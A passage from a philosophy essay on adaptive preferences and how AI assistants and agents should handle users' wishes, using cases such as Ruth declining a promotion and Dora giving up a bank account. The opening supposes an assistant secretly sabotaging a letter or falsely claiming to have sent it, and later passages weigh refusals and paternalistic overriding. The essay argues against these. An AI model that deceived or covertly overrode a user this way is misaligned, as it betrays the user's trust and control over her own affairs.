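5. It can act against her wish. It might deliberately write such a half-hearted letter that her manager keeps the offer open, or, if it has access to her email, tell her that it has sent the letter when it hasn't.

If Ruth's preference isn't autonomous, the last two options may look more attractive. But, as with the Deferential Wife, that alone doesn't justify overriding her. A company that wanted its assistant to decline Ruth's request for her own good would still need to justify doing so, and a short message would hardly provide enough evidence.

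If the assistant refused to write the letter, Ruth would probably still turn down the promotion, since she could write the letter herself in ten minutes. She would mainly learn not to mention her husband to the assistant. If he later became violent, she might be less likely to ask it for help.

Acting against Ruth's wish is worse because it requires deceiving her. On Oshana's theory, her problem is that another person controls her life, so it would be strange for the assistant to try to help by taking over some of that control. It could also be dangerous, since her husband might find out that her employer still expects her to take the job and blame her for it.

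Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, gives a Kantian argument against this kind of interference. Wright imagines refusing a medical treatment out of fear of the pain, though she knows she needs it. An AI built to satisfy her preferences might assume that she really wants the treatment, and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright thinks a better AI would first respect her will and then help her with her fear. Overriding Ruth would be even harder to defend, because Ruth believes that she ought to turn down the job, whereas the patient in Wright's example already agrees with the AI that she ought to have the treatment.

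The assistant may have other reasons to decline a request. If Ruth wanted the letter to falsely accuse a colleague of harassment, the assistant should refuse, however autonomous she was. So a person's autonomy, or lack of it, isn't enough to determine whether the assistant should comply.

The choice among the first three options depends on how much an interruption would help and how much it would annoy. Suppose 100 people make requests like Ruth's, and a question about their reasons would help 10 of them but annoy the other 90. Asking does more good than harm if it helps each of the 10 more than nine times as much as it annoys each of the others. A short question could easily pass this test if some of the 10 are afraid and would welcome a chance to say so. A lecture about equality in marriage probably wouldn't, because it would annoy people more and might stop those who are afraid from replying.

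In Ruth's case, the assistant should write the letter and ask whether she would like to add a sentence about being considered for promotion in future. People often include such a sentence, so the question doesn't imply that anything is wrong with her marriage. It also gives her an easy way to mention any doubts. The assistant should ask about her husband's behaviour only if she seems frightened or says something worrying. It should treat a man the same way if his wife wants him to turn down a job.

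### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), which contains the company's rules for how its models should behave, describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers. It states that OpenAI aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. The same sentence mentions people's ability to use the tool and adapt it to their needs, so autonomy here seems to mean roughly the freedom to get the help one wants, which is less demanding than anything in the table. Under this rule, Ruth would get her letter without having to show that she had reflected on it.

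OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that its models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is not a goal for the models to pursue on their own. A model that tried to promote equality between men and women by refusing to write Ruth's letter would come very close to pursuing such a goal.

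OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later changes. The October 2025 version added guidance about users who show signs of delusions or mania. It also discouraged language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the assistant, and its examples include relationship advice. So the assistant shouldn't present itself as the only one who understands Ruth, even if her husband treats her badly. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified what assistants should do about false or unsupported premises. This would help if Ruth wrongly thought the law required her husband's permission for her to change jobs. It would be harder to apply to her belief that wives shouldn't earn more than their husbands, because that is a moral view.

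Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, discusses reflection more directly, allowing people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also to care about their long-term well-being. It warns against flattery and unhealthy dependence, but also against paternalism and moralising.

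This last test concerns how people use the assistant, not how they live. Ruth would presumably be happy on reflection to have had help with her letter, whether or not she was right to turn down the job. Under the constitution, concern for her long-term well-being could give Claude a reason to mention that the promotion might be postponed, but respect for her decisions about her own life would count against pressing the point. Both companies' published principles therefore support helping Ruth as she asked, perhaps with some added information.

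### An agent that works for her for years

Now suppose an AI agent manages Ruth's email, calendar and savings. She tells it to turn down any job offer her husband wouldn't like. Over the next ten years, it declines dozens of offers and approaches from recruiters.

When Ruth asked for a single letter, she knew which job she was turning down. If the agent answered every offer before she saw it, she might no longer know what she could have had. Her wish to stay in her present job might have been autonomous at first, but after ten years it would be harder to say that it had survived the presence of alternatives, as Terlazzo requires. The agent would also help create the conditions that worry Oshana, because it would be running much of Ruth's life according to her husband's wishes.

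In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents. An agent should stay within limits that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also avoid irreversible actions where it can, and tell the user about any it takes. Ruth agreed to have the offers declined, but each refusal is hard to undo, so the agent could show her each offer before replying, or at least send her a regular list of those it has declined.

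Her reasons may also disappear if her husband retires, dies or changes his mind about her career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences change through learning, reflection and drift, and that it is hard to decide how much weight to give past, present and future preferences. Ruth might want the agent to protect her marriage from her ambition when she is 35, then wish at 50 that it hadn't. The agent can avoid choosing between these preferences by asking her, when they set up the arrangement, whether she wants to review it every year or after a major change in her life. Asking every week might pressure her into changing her mind just to end the questions.

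Over ten years, the agent would also influence what she wants. Edelman and colleagues worry that assistants could lead people away from what they originally cared about and towards simpler goals that are easier to optimise. An agent that tried to keep Ruth content might often tell her how good her evenings at home are. Another might try to make her more ambitious, and succeed. If she later thanked either agent, her gratitude would be as little evidence that it had served her well as a cult member's gratitude is that the cult did.

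Unlike an assistant that writes one letter, a long-term agent therefore needs to keep Ruth informed and make it easy for her to change her instructions. Even a procedural theorist has reason to want this, since the agent can't keep following the preferences Ruth endorses unless it can find out when they change. Suppose her husband asks the agent to hide a very good job offer from her. She has told it to decline jobs he wouldn't like, but she hasn't agreed to have offers hidden from her. If she asks what offers she has had, the agent should tell her about all of them.

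## Should AI products stay neutral about how people ought to live?

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's principles, Ruth could turn down her promotion without the assistant having to decide whether wives should defer to their husbands. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting something similar, with "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice".

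Many philosophers support liberal neutrality, the view that government institutions should not favour one reasonable idea of the good life over another. John Rawls wrote in 1993 that a neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" any comprehensive doctrine, meaning a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong (quoted in Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*).

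Ronald Dworkin argued that governments should stay neutral about what makes life worth living because citizens disagree about it, and a government that prefers one answer fails to treat them as equals. Charles Larmore defended neutrality on the grounds that a state makes people obey by threatening them. He argued that it respects them as reasoning beings only if it can justify its rules without relying on ideals they reasonably reject.

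Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. Suppose a government requires all girls to stay at school until they are sixteen, so that they can earn a living and take part in politics. The policy is neutral in aim if the government isn't trying to weaken any religion, but it isn't neutral in effect if some girls leave their parents' strict religious community as a result. Rawls thought no government could achieve neutrality of effect, because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to maintain than others.

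### From a neutral state to a neutral theory of autonomy

John Christman used neutrality in 2004 to criticise theories on which autonomy requires particular values or relationships. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A just state doesn't favour one reasonable idea of the good life over another.
2. A liberal state relies on an idea of autonomy, for example to decide whose choices it may not override.
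3. If that idea requires people to hold certain values or to live as equals, the state favours the ways of life that include them.
4. So a liberal state should rely on a content-neutral idea of autonomy.

The conclusion is a rule for officials, as is Narayan's low standard for autonomy. Even if the argument succeeds, the Deferential Wife might still not be autonomous.

Premise 3 is also too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fabian Freyenhagen replies that a weak substantive account can be compatible with liberalism, as long as reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept its values. A nun and a trade unionist might agree that people should regard themselves as fit to run their own lives, but they are less likely to agree that nobody can autonomously choose obedience. So the argument counts more against strong substantive accounts than against weak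 ones.

Suzy Killmister and Natalie Stoljar have both written about how liberal worries over perfectionism bear on theories of autonomy. Much depends on how a state uses the theory. If a state uses a demanding standard of autonomy to decide whose refusal of medical treatment stands, it takes a right away from people whose values don't meet it. Using the same standard to decide where to fund women's refuges gives people a service without taking anything from them.

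### Is neutrality itself a moral view?

Perfectionists think institutions may act on a judgement about what makes a life good. Joseph Raz defended a liberal version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, and that they need a range of worthwhile options to choose from. A government may therefore support good options and discourage bad ones, for instance by subsidising theatres and taxing casinos, but it should use coercion only to prevent harm.

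Raz's view explains why neutral liberals have trouble justifying a state's careful protection of autonomy if autonomy includes the freedom to choose something worthless. Christman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks a liberal who wants to keep autonomy neutral must answer that the capacity to decide has value whatever people decide.

Perfectionists can add that neutrality itself rests on a value, respect for persons. Dworkin and Larmore could agree, since each starts from a form of respect. They wanted neutrality only between reasonable ideas of the good life.

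Respect for persons also limits what neutrality protects. A neutral state needn't accommodate a man who wants the law to make all wives obey their husbands, because he is denying that women are his equals. A wife who believes that she should obey her own husband makes no such demand on other women. So a state can be neutral about whether women stay at home without being neutral about whether they have equal rights.

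### Does a company owe its users the same?

Larmore's argument doesn't easily apply to companies, because it depends on force. No AI company can fine Ruth for ignoring its advice. She can close the app, try a rival or ask her sister. Some people also want an adviser with a point of view. If a woman downloads an assistant advertised as offering Calvinist guidance, the company doesn't wrong her by providing it. And in the United States, as Fisher and colleagues note, the First Amendment protects companies' speech, so a law requiring them to be neutral might be unconstitutional.

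But companies now advise a great many people. More than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). Most of them presumably wanted help with an email or a recipe and weren't choosing a philosophy of life. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* cites research in which AI-generated messages influenced people's attitudes to gun control and climate action. Being able to leave protects a user from this kind of influence only if she notices it and can switch to a product that would influence her differently. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2025 that most models had a liberal bias, so switching might not have changed much.

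Dworkin's argument therefore applies better than Larmore's. A company that offers one general-purpose adviser to everybody, and quietly steers users towards the way of life it prefers, doesn't treat its customers as equals. Its duty to do so is weaker than a government's, because a company can often meet it by being open about what it favours. A company may sell an openly Catholic assistant, whereas a government that favoured Catholics would wrong its other citizens even if it announced the fact.

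Christman's argument is strongest against a company that wants its assistant to refuse requests from users it judges not to be autonomous, since those users would lose a service because of their values. The argument is much weaker against an assistant that only offers them more information.

Governments can also demand neutrality as customers. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* describes an American memorandum, M-26-04, under which AI bought by federal agencies must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The requirement assumes that a model can be neutral.

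### Can a language model be neutral?

Fisher and colleagues think AI products can't stay neutral. A moderate view between left and right is still a political position, and taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can be sure what a developer intended or predict all the consequences of an answer. People's biases enter through the training data and the ratings that developers use. Even a model that was neutral on average could lean one way in a particular conversation.

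They nevertheless want developers to get closer to neutrality, and quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight techniques for this, each with a drawback. They are writing about politics, but the techniques also apply if Ruth asks whether a wife should put her husband's career first.

| Technique | What an assistant would do | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | Ruth gets no help |
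| Avoidance | Offer related facts, such as how many couples both work | The choice of facts can suggest an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out the reasonable views | The developer has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Give an answer and label its bias | The answer can still influence her |
| Uniform neutrality | Give everyone the same answer | It ignores her circumstances |
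| Reflective neutrality | Mirror the user's own view | It may reinforce that view |
| System transparency | Answer as usual, while its developer publishes its general leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Be one of many products with different leanings | Users have to find out how they differ |

The two kinds of neutrality in the middle of the table conflict. Under uniform neutrality, Ruth and her husband would get the same answer. Under reflective neutrality, both their assistants would agree that his career comes first. The developer would have treated them alike, and both would be more certain that she should turn down the job.

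Fisher and colleagues also tested several models from 2024 and early 2025. They thought a model should present several views on political questions, and GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time. But they thought it should directly answer questions about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and GPT-4o did so only 64.6% of the time. On these rights questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question another 16.7% of the time.

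Companies have since replaced these models, and the percentages are rough because GPT-4o classified the answers, agreeing with human checkers 75% of the time in a small sample. Assistants should still avoid presenting the Declaration's equal rights in marriage as one reasonable view among several, because neutrality itself depends on equality.

Balanced answers can also leave an unfair process in place. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, notes that people often expect fairness to require more than neutrality, because democratic theorists also care who chooses the evidence and who acts on the result. An assistant could give Ruth and her husband three arguments each, even though he chose the question and will make the decision.

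### How a neutral default can favour one side

Suppose 1,000 couples who are expecting a baby ask an assistant which parent should work part-time, and it always recommends the lower earner. If the woman earns less in 800 couples and the man earns less in 200, the assistant will advise 800 women and 200 men to cut their hours. This happens even though its rule doesn't mention sex, and even if nobody at the company that made it believes mothers belong at home.

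The advice is also partly self-fulfilling. After a few years of part-time work, the 800 women will probably be even further behind their husbands in pay, and when they ask again about a second child, the wider gap will support the same answer under the same rule. By then, some of the women may no longer want a career. If the company trains its next assistant on what satisfied couples chose, the company will be counting these adapted preferences as evidence that the advice was good.

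Rawls's point still holds, since every default has effects, including a default of having the higher earner stay at home. Unequal numbers alone don't prove that anyone did wrong. The problem is that the assistant treats the pay gap as simply a fact about each couple, when discrimination may have helped create it. The company could correct this without deciding how families should live. Its assistant could calculate how each arrangement would affect both parents' earnings and pensions over twenty years, then ask what else matters to them. Couples who still preferred the traditional arrangement could choose it.

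A company might instead try to be neutral by following whatever most people prefer. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, gives a reason for caution. If the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to plan the study of artificial intelligence had built it with the values of their time, we would now find those values repressive. If people had also used it as widely as they use chatbots now, its popularity would have made those values harder to change. Freedman adds that the usual way of training models on human ratings works like a vote, under a rule that can give minorities too little weight.

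Freedman proposes holding the vote openly. A "jury" of small models, each trained to predict one person's preferences, ranks the possible answers, and developers add new jurors as society changes. This would let outsiders inspect how the system combines people's views. It would do less about adaptive preferences, because it follows changes in values only after they happen. For example, a jury from 1956 with as many women as men might still have voted for wives to stay at home.

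### Helping each user by her own lights

Another way to avoid imposing values is to give each person an adviser that works from that person's own values. The Oxford philosopher Benjamin Lang discusses what such an adviser should do when a person's values change in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (2025). The adviser could follow whatever she now aspires to, or hold her to some fixed point. Lang recommends "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out conflicts between what she says she values, what she hopes to value and how she behaves, and she helps work out the answer.

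In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) objects that this overlooks power. He draws on Judith Shklar's liberalism of fear, which puts preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. In his view, personalised advisers could stabilise domination by turning structural injustices into individual challenges. For example, an underpaid woman might get excellent coaching in staying calm and never discover that her colleagues are underpaid too. Queloz proposes three constraints: advisers should put preventing domination first, follow norms that the public can contest, and recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised.

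He also doubts that a user can reason with such an adviser on equal terms. If she disowns a value, it can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that we would take such evidence seriously if it came from thirty close friends and relatives.

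This comparison works badly for adapted preferences. If a wife has given way 132 times and objects on the 133rd, her objection is an outlier in her own record. But she may have given way because she had no choice, and her thirty friends and relatives may have been telling her to give way all along.

Lang also denies that personalisation makes people less political, because its effect depends on the user. One user might want to understand politics better, while another might seek non-attachment above all, so that for him oppression is "merely a psychological obstacle". Lang accepts that preventing domination should come before serving people's aspirations, and he supports public contestability. But he would not build civic beliefs into the adviser, because it would then no longer be personalised.

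The second user needn't be making a mistake, as the Stoics would point out. But he might have taken up non-attachment because resistance seemed hopeless, and an adviser that works only from his aspirations would treat him the same either way. An adviser could instead tell him that what his employer is doing is illegal and that a union is fighting it, without telling him to care. If Lang puts preventing domination first, he should want the adviser to do at least this.

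Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, go further and doubt that a neutral agent is the right ideal. They argue that a good doctor promotes health as well as following instructions, and that ordinary safety rules already contain unacknowledged values. For example, an assistant may refuse to help with a bomb but agree to make a factory farm more efficient. To avoid paternalism, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals.

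Requiring consent would stop a company from imposing its values on a user, but it wouldn't address values that other people have already taught her. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an assistant's memory could give reflective values priority over impulsive requests. But the wife at the sink in Friedman's example wants to be obedient, so such an assistant might treat her reluctance as an impulse and help her overcome it.

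### Would an objective floor help?

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject the idea that an AI should follow whatever values people have. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through personal connections. They regard tolerance of such practices as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, not a character defect. But an AI that helped everyone adapt would make those institutions harder to change.

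They therefore propose a minimum standard that local preferences can't override. An AI should aim at competence, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, it should adapt to people's language and customs, and to real disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism. On some questions they see "no neutral pluralistic middle option". Where most parents believe in hitting children, for example, an AI must either go along with the belief or override it.

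One objection is that the floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that they speak from within a tradition, but reply that we can check each part of the floor against something other than opinion. A forecast, for example, turns out right or wrong no matter who made it. By contrast, they think views about gender roles have no such test.

That contrast shows that the floor does little to address adapted preferences. Kazeev and Phan say their commitments keep an AI from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. But by their count, parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate assistant would have to tell a parent that hitting harms children. To conclude that the parent shouldn't do it, the assistant would also need a moral premise, and the floor doesn't contain one.

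The floor would give Ruth some protection, because an assistant would have to correct her factual mistakes and couldn't lie to her for her own good. But Kazeev and Phan measure competence by how well an assistant serves the user's goal. If Ruth's goal is to be an obedient wife, a competent assistant will help her become a better one.

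## Could a minimum of basic capabilities limit an assistant's deference?

Kazeev and Phan's floor requires competence and accuracy, but it doesn't include any claim about what institutions owe people. Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities consists of such claims. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, holds that a decent political order must secure at least a minimum level of ten capabilities for every citizen:

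1. Life: being able to live to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: including adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault and domestic violence, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: including an adequate education and freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: being able to love, grieve and feel justified anger without constant fear.
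6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it.
7. Affiliation: living with other people, and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh and enjoy free time.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

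Each capability has a threshold, the minimum that Nussbaum thinks human dignity requires. A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so a government that feeds people well still wrongs them if it bans their religion. Her theory leaves open how to deal with most inequalities above the thresholds.

### Being able to eat

Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities, not functionings, which are the things people actually do or are. In an example she borrows from Sen, a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat. A government should make sure both can get food, then let them decide whether to eat it. Her list differs in this respect from the interests Gabriel considers as a target for AI, since someone can have a capability and never use it.

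She makes a few exceptions. Governments may require children to go to school, because they will need an education as adults. And governments should prohibit slavery even if someone signs a contract to become a slave.

Nussbaum is writing about governments, but a company could adapt her theory into a rule for its assistant:

- If a user is above all the thresholds, the assistant defers to her.
- If she is below one, the assistant still helps with what she asks, but also looks for ways to give her more options.
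- In either case, it refuses to help close off a basic capability for good.

Suppose Hana asks for a meal plan for Ramadan, when she will eat only before dawn and after sunset. The assistant should write the plan. It might add that people with diabetes should see a doctor first, as it would for anyone planning a fast. But it has no reason to ask whether her faith is an adaptive preference, because she has food in the house and can stop fasting whenever she likes.

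If Hana's mother-in-law keeps the kitchen locked all year, Hana is below the threshold for food, even if she would have fasted anyway. If she mentions the locked kitchen, the assistant should still write the plan, and also help her think about where else she could get a meal. Under this rule, the assistant does not need to work out whether her wish to fast is autonomous before deciding what to do.

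### Signing away a bank account

Dora shares a bank account with her husband. She believes that husbands should handle the money, so she asks an AI agent to remove her name from the account. Her wages will still go into it, but she won't be able to buy food, see a doctor or rent a room without asking him.

The agent can give Dora most of what she wants. It can stop sending her statements and arrange for her husband to pay all the bills, while her name stays on the account. She would never have to think about money, but she could get some if she needed it.

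If Dora insists on removing her name, the agent should find out whether she could undo this later. In many places she could open another account and ask her employer to pay her wages into it. In that case, the agent could explain how to do that and carry out her request. It should refuse if she would have no practical way to undo the change, for example because she can't open an account without her husband's permission.

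Nussbaum's theory offers two reasons to be particularly careful about money, both of which she takes from the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit. First, some capabilities are "fertile", meaning they help secure others. Vasanti's loan from SEWA helped her to work, take part in politics and avoid going back to her abusive husband. Second, people need to be able to count on a capability in future. Dora's husband may give her money whenever she asks, but he could stop at any time.

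But the last part of the rule is too broad. Sterilisation permanently ends a woman's ability to have children, and choice about reproduction is on Nussbaum's list, yet an assistant should help a woman who wants the operation to find a surgeon. Nussbaum herself treats selling organs, taking hard drugs and playing dangerous sports as matters on which reasonable people disagree.

Slavery differs from these cases because it puts one person in another's power. Dora's request would also do this, to a much smaller degree, but sterilisation wouldn't. So it would be better for the assistant to refuse only when a step would put the user under someone else's control with no practical way out. It could then help a nun give away her property, as long as she could leave the convent.

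### London and Heidari's two conditions

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to define when an AI system benefits someone. A person's freedom, in their model, is the set of lives open to her, given her resources, her own characteristics and the society she lives in. Her "real freedom" is the part of that set in which she is above the threshold for every basic capability. An interaction with her is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

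1. If she has any real freedom, the interaction must leave her at least one life above all the thresholds.
2. For each of the best lives she could have led, judged by her own considered values, it must leave her one that she would rate at least as highly.

Removing Dora's name from the account changes the set of lives open to her, whereas Hana's fast is a choice within her set and leaves it unchanged. But the second condition might not protect Dora, because it relies on her own values. If she thinks wives shouldn't handle money, she may lose nothing she rates highly. The first condition protects her whatever she values, provided she started above the thresholds.

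London and Heidari say that the lives people value most usually lie above the thresholds, at least for adults who don't live in poverty or under severe oppression. Sen and Nussbaum are mainly concerned with people in those circumstances. The first condition is also quite weak, since it would still hold if a woman lost all but one of her acceptable ways to live. London and Heidari can allow this because the second condition protects whatever else matters to her, but that doesn't help much if she has learned to want very little.

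The model works better for separating trivial benefits from important ones. London and Heidari call a benefit meaningful only if it improves a person's basic capabilities or plans. A voice-controlled speaker gives people the new option of playing music without picking up a phone, but for many users it improves neither. An AI system that plans meals and shopping, however, might help an older person with failing memory to go on living independently.

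Later work has stayed close to Nussbaum. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her list as one that people may add to but can't remove anything from without violating human dignity. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) also starts from her version and emphasises that people must be free to choose whether to use a capability.

### Counting options instead of listing them

Some AI researchers try to do without a list by measuring how many options a person has. Their measure, called empowerment, is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. Suppose Dora can press any of four buttons, and each one reliably produces a different outcome. If she is equally likely to press each button, anyone who sees the outcome learns which one she pressed, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. With eight buttons and eight outcomes, it would be 3 bits.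 If the outcome didn't depend on which button she pressed, it would be zero.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained AI assistants to increase a person's empowerment without guessing what she wanted. In one study, 20 people tried to land a spacecraft in a computer game with help from an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They succeeded 33% of the time with a copilot trained partly on a rough measure of empowerment, and 17% of the time with an ordinary one. But when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and keep the craft hovering.

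Marriage, children and religious vows rule out other options, so an assistant trying to maximise empowerment might discourage them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) acknowledges that empowerment can conflict with a goal that limits what a person can do afterwards. A minimum of basic capabilities largely avoids this problem, because people well above it can give up many options without falling below it.

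In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. They trained it to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer would have a choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The approach works well for routine code, but a similar assistant for everyday life might take over the Deferential Wife's decisions, as Schiller and colleagues fear, because her deference makes them easy to predict.

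Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, criticise London and Heidari's approach because a list of basic capabilities is hard to compile, and an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. They instead measure how many possible goals a person can reach, and how reliably. Ignoring delays, four goals that Dora can certainly reach score 2 bits. If her husband takes over the account and agrees to half of her requests for money, she has only an even chance of reaching each goal. With the setting that Heitzig and Potham suggest, the four goals then score log₂(4 × ½²) = 0 bits, the same as one certain goal. Their measure therefore captures much of what Nussbaum means by being able to count on a capability. It also gives more weight to people with less power, so an AI system using it would have a reason not to transfer control from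 Dora to a more powerful husband.

But the measure doesn't depend on which goals a person can reach. If Dora can buy food, see a doctor, visit her sister or rent a room, she has 2 bits. If she lost all four options and gained a choice of eight television channels, she would have 3 bits.

Defenders can reply that food, health and money help people reach many other goals later. Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to consider people's power over the long term, so a system that understood the world well would probably protect Dora's food supply. This reply works less well for respect, because someone whose family humiliates her every day may still be able to reach most of her possible goals.

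Somebody also has to decide what counts as a separate goal, since eight channels could be eight goals or one. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the possible goals from what large language models have learned, using statistical data about what people want. If few women in the data had hoped to own land, the resulting set might include few of the goals that land would help them reach. So a measure designed to ignore people's current preferences could still reflect adapted ones.

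*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives empowerment a smaller role. An AI system would focus on keeping a person's options open when its estimates of her preferences were uncertain, conflicting or unstable. This would suit someone torn about giving up her bank account, but it might not protect Dora, whose preference is clear and steady, unless the system also doubted that a steady preference was a good guide to what she would want in other circumstances.

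### What European law forbids

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act sets a narrower legal minimum. According to the law firm Wiggin, it bans AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" with the aim or effect of distorting her behaviour. The ban applies only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets this ban and the neighbouring ban on manipulation as meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

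The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission has published guidelines on it, which are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports one of the guidelines' examples, an AI system that shows adverts for predatory financial products to people in low-income areas who are in a dire financial situation.

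Dora's agent probably wouldn't break this law by removing her name from the account. Her financial dependence might count as a vulnerability, but the agent carried out her request and didn't exploit that dependence to change what she did. A lender's chatbot that looked for wives without an income and talked them into pledging their jewellery would be much more likely to break it. The law also doesn't require an assistant to give anybody more options, so a company that wanted to follow Nussbaum would have to go beyond it.

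### Who would write the list?

Nussbaum offers her list as a proposal open to debate. She expects each country to work out the details through its constitution and courts, and to set the thresholds partly through democratic politics. A company that sells the same assistant in many countries has no such process. It could follow local law, but Nussbaum points out that for centuries people didn't understand that a woman's right to refuse sex with her husband was crucial to her bodily integrity. A list based on the law of those times would have left out that right.

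A survey of users might have left it out too. Nussbaum thinks the quality of the arguments should decide what belongs on the list, because people's preferences may be distorted. But then the company would be judging the arguments, and users couldn't vote the company out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. The criticism seems even stronger when a company writes the list.

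The company could reduce this problem by using two lists. The assistant might refuse requests only to protect a few things that almost everyone needs, such as food, physical safety, some money and the ability to leave. It could use Nussbaum's full list when deciding what other options to mention. A mistake in the longer list would then usually lead only to an unwanted suggestion.

### What can an assistant learn from a conversation?

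Users tend to tell an assistant what they do, not what they could do. A request for a plan with one meal a day might come from someone who is fasting or from someone who can afford only one meal. Nussbaum notes a similar difficulty with voting. Researchers usually infer that people are able to vote from whether they do, but someone who can vote may choose not to.

An assistant can ask, though, and "Could you eat earlier if you felt ill?" is easier to answer than whether a wish is really one's own. Dora's agent could ask whether she could get money next month if she and her husband disagreed. She might not know, or might be afraid to say, but she wouldn't need to analyse her upbringing to answer.

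Software should not turn her answers into ten scores and decide whether she is below a threshold. London and Heidari use numbers to make their definitions precise, but they say they don't currently intend anyone to automate the model and expect serious ethical and technical problems if someone tries. The assistant should usually assume that a user is above the thresholds unless she says something that suggests otherwise or asks for a step as drastic as Dora's.

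### When the user doesn't want the protection

Suppose the agent warns Dora that she would have no way to get another account, and she replies that she understands and wants her name removed anyway. Nussbaum's usual answer is that people needn't use their capabilities, so Dora could keep her name on the account and never touch the money. But Dora may think that even leaving her name there is disloyal. In that case, the agent can't both protect her capability and respect her view of marriage.

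London and Heidari describe a case in which interfering with someone is justified. A man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong train, and his friend pulls him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go, the man has missed an important fact, there is no time to tell him, and being dragged off a train is no worse than ending up in the wrong part of the city. Dora, by contrast, knows what she is doing, and the agent has time to tell her anything she has missed. By London and Heidari's standards, it would be wrong to stop her for her own good.

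Their first condition still implies that the agent shouldn't remove her name if this would leave her without any life above the thresholds. These two conclusions are compatible, because the agent can refuse to do something for Dora without preventing her from doing it. It can tell her that it won't make the change and that she can ask the bank herself. It shouldn't pretend that the form has failed or warn the bank without telling her.

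This works only if Dora has another way to reach her bank. If the bank has closed its branches and deals with customers only through their AI agents, the agent's refusal would stop her from making the change. A company that wants its assistant to refuse such requests should therefore make sure users can still act without it.

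## Can an assistant strengthen a person's own capacity to reflect?

The agent may protect Dora's access to money by refusing to take her name off the bank account, but the refusal does not help her work out what she wants. The philosopher Diana Meyers thinks people can get better at this. She calls the ability autonomy competency and describes it as a repertoire of skills.

The skills fall into three groups. Self-discovery skills help people find out what they feel and care about, for example by noticing that they dread Sunday evenings. Self-definition skills help them decide what kind of person to be, which may mean changing what they care about. Self-direction skills help them live by that decision, even when other people disapprove.

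Meyers's later definition describes the authentic self as an "evolving collocation of attributes" that emerges as a person reflects, deliberates and acts. In 1987 she had described acting autonomously as doing what one "really wants", which can sound as if each person has a true self waiting to be found, and the later definition corrects that impression. If Meyers is right, an assistant can't work out from Dora's messages what she really wants and then serve that, because part of the answer won't exist until Dora has done some reflecting.

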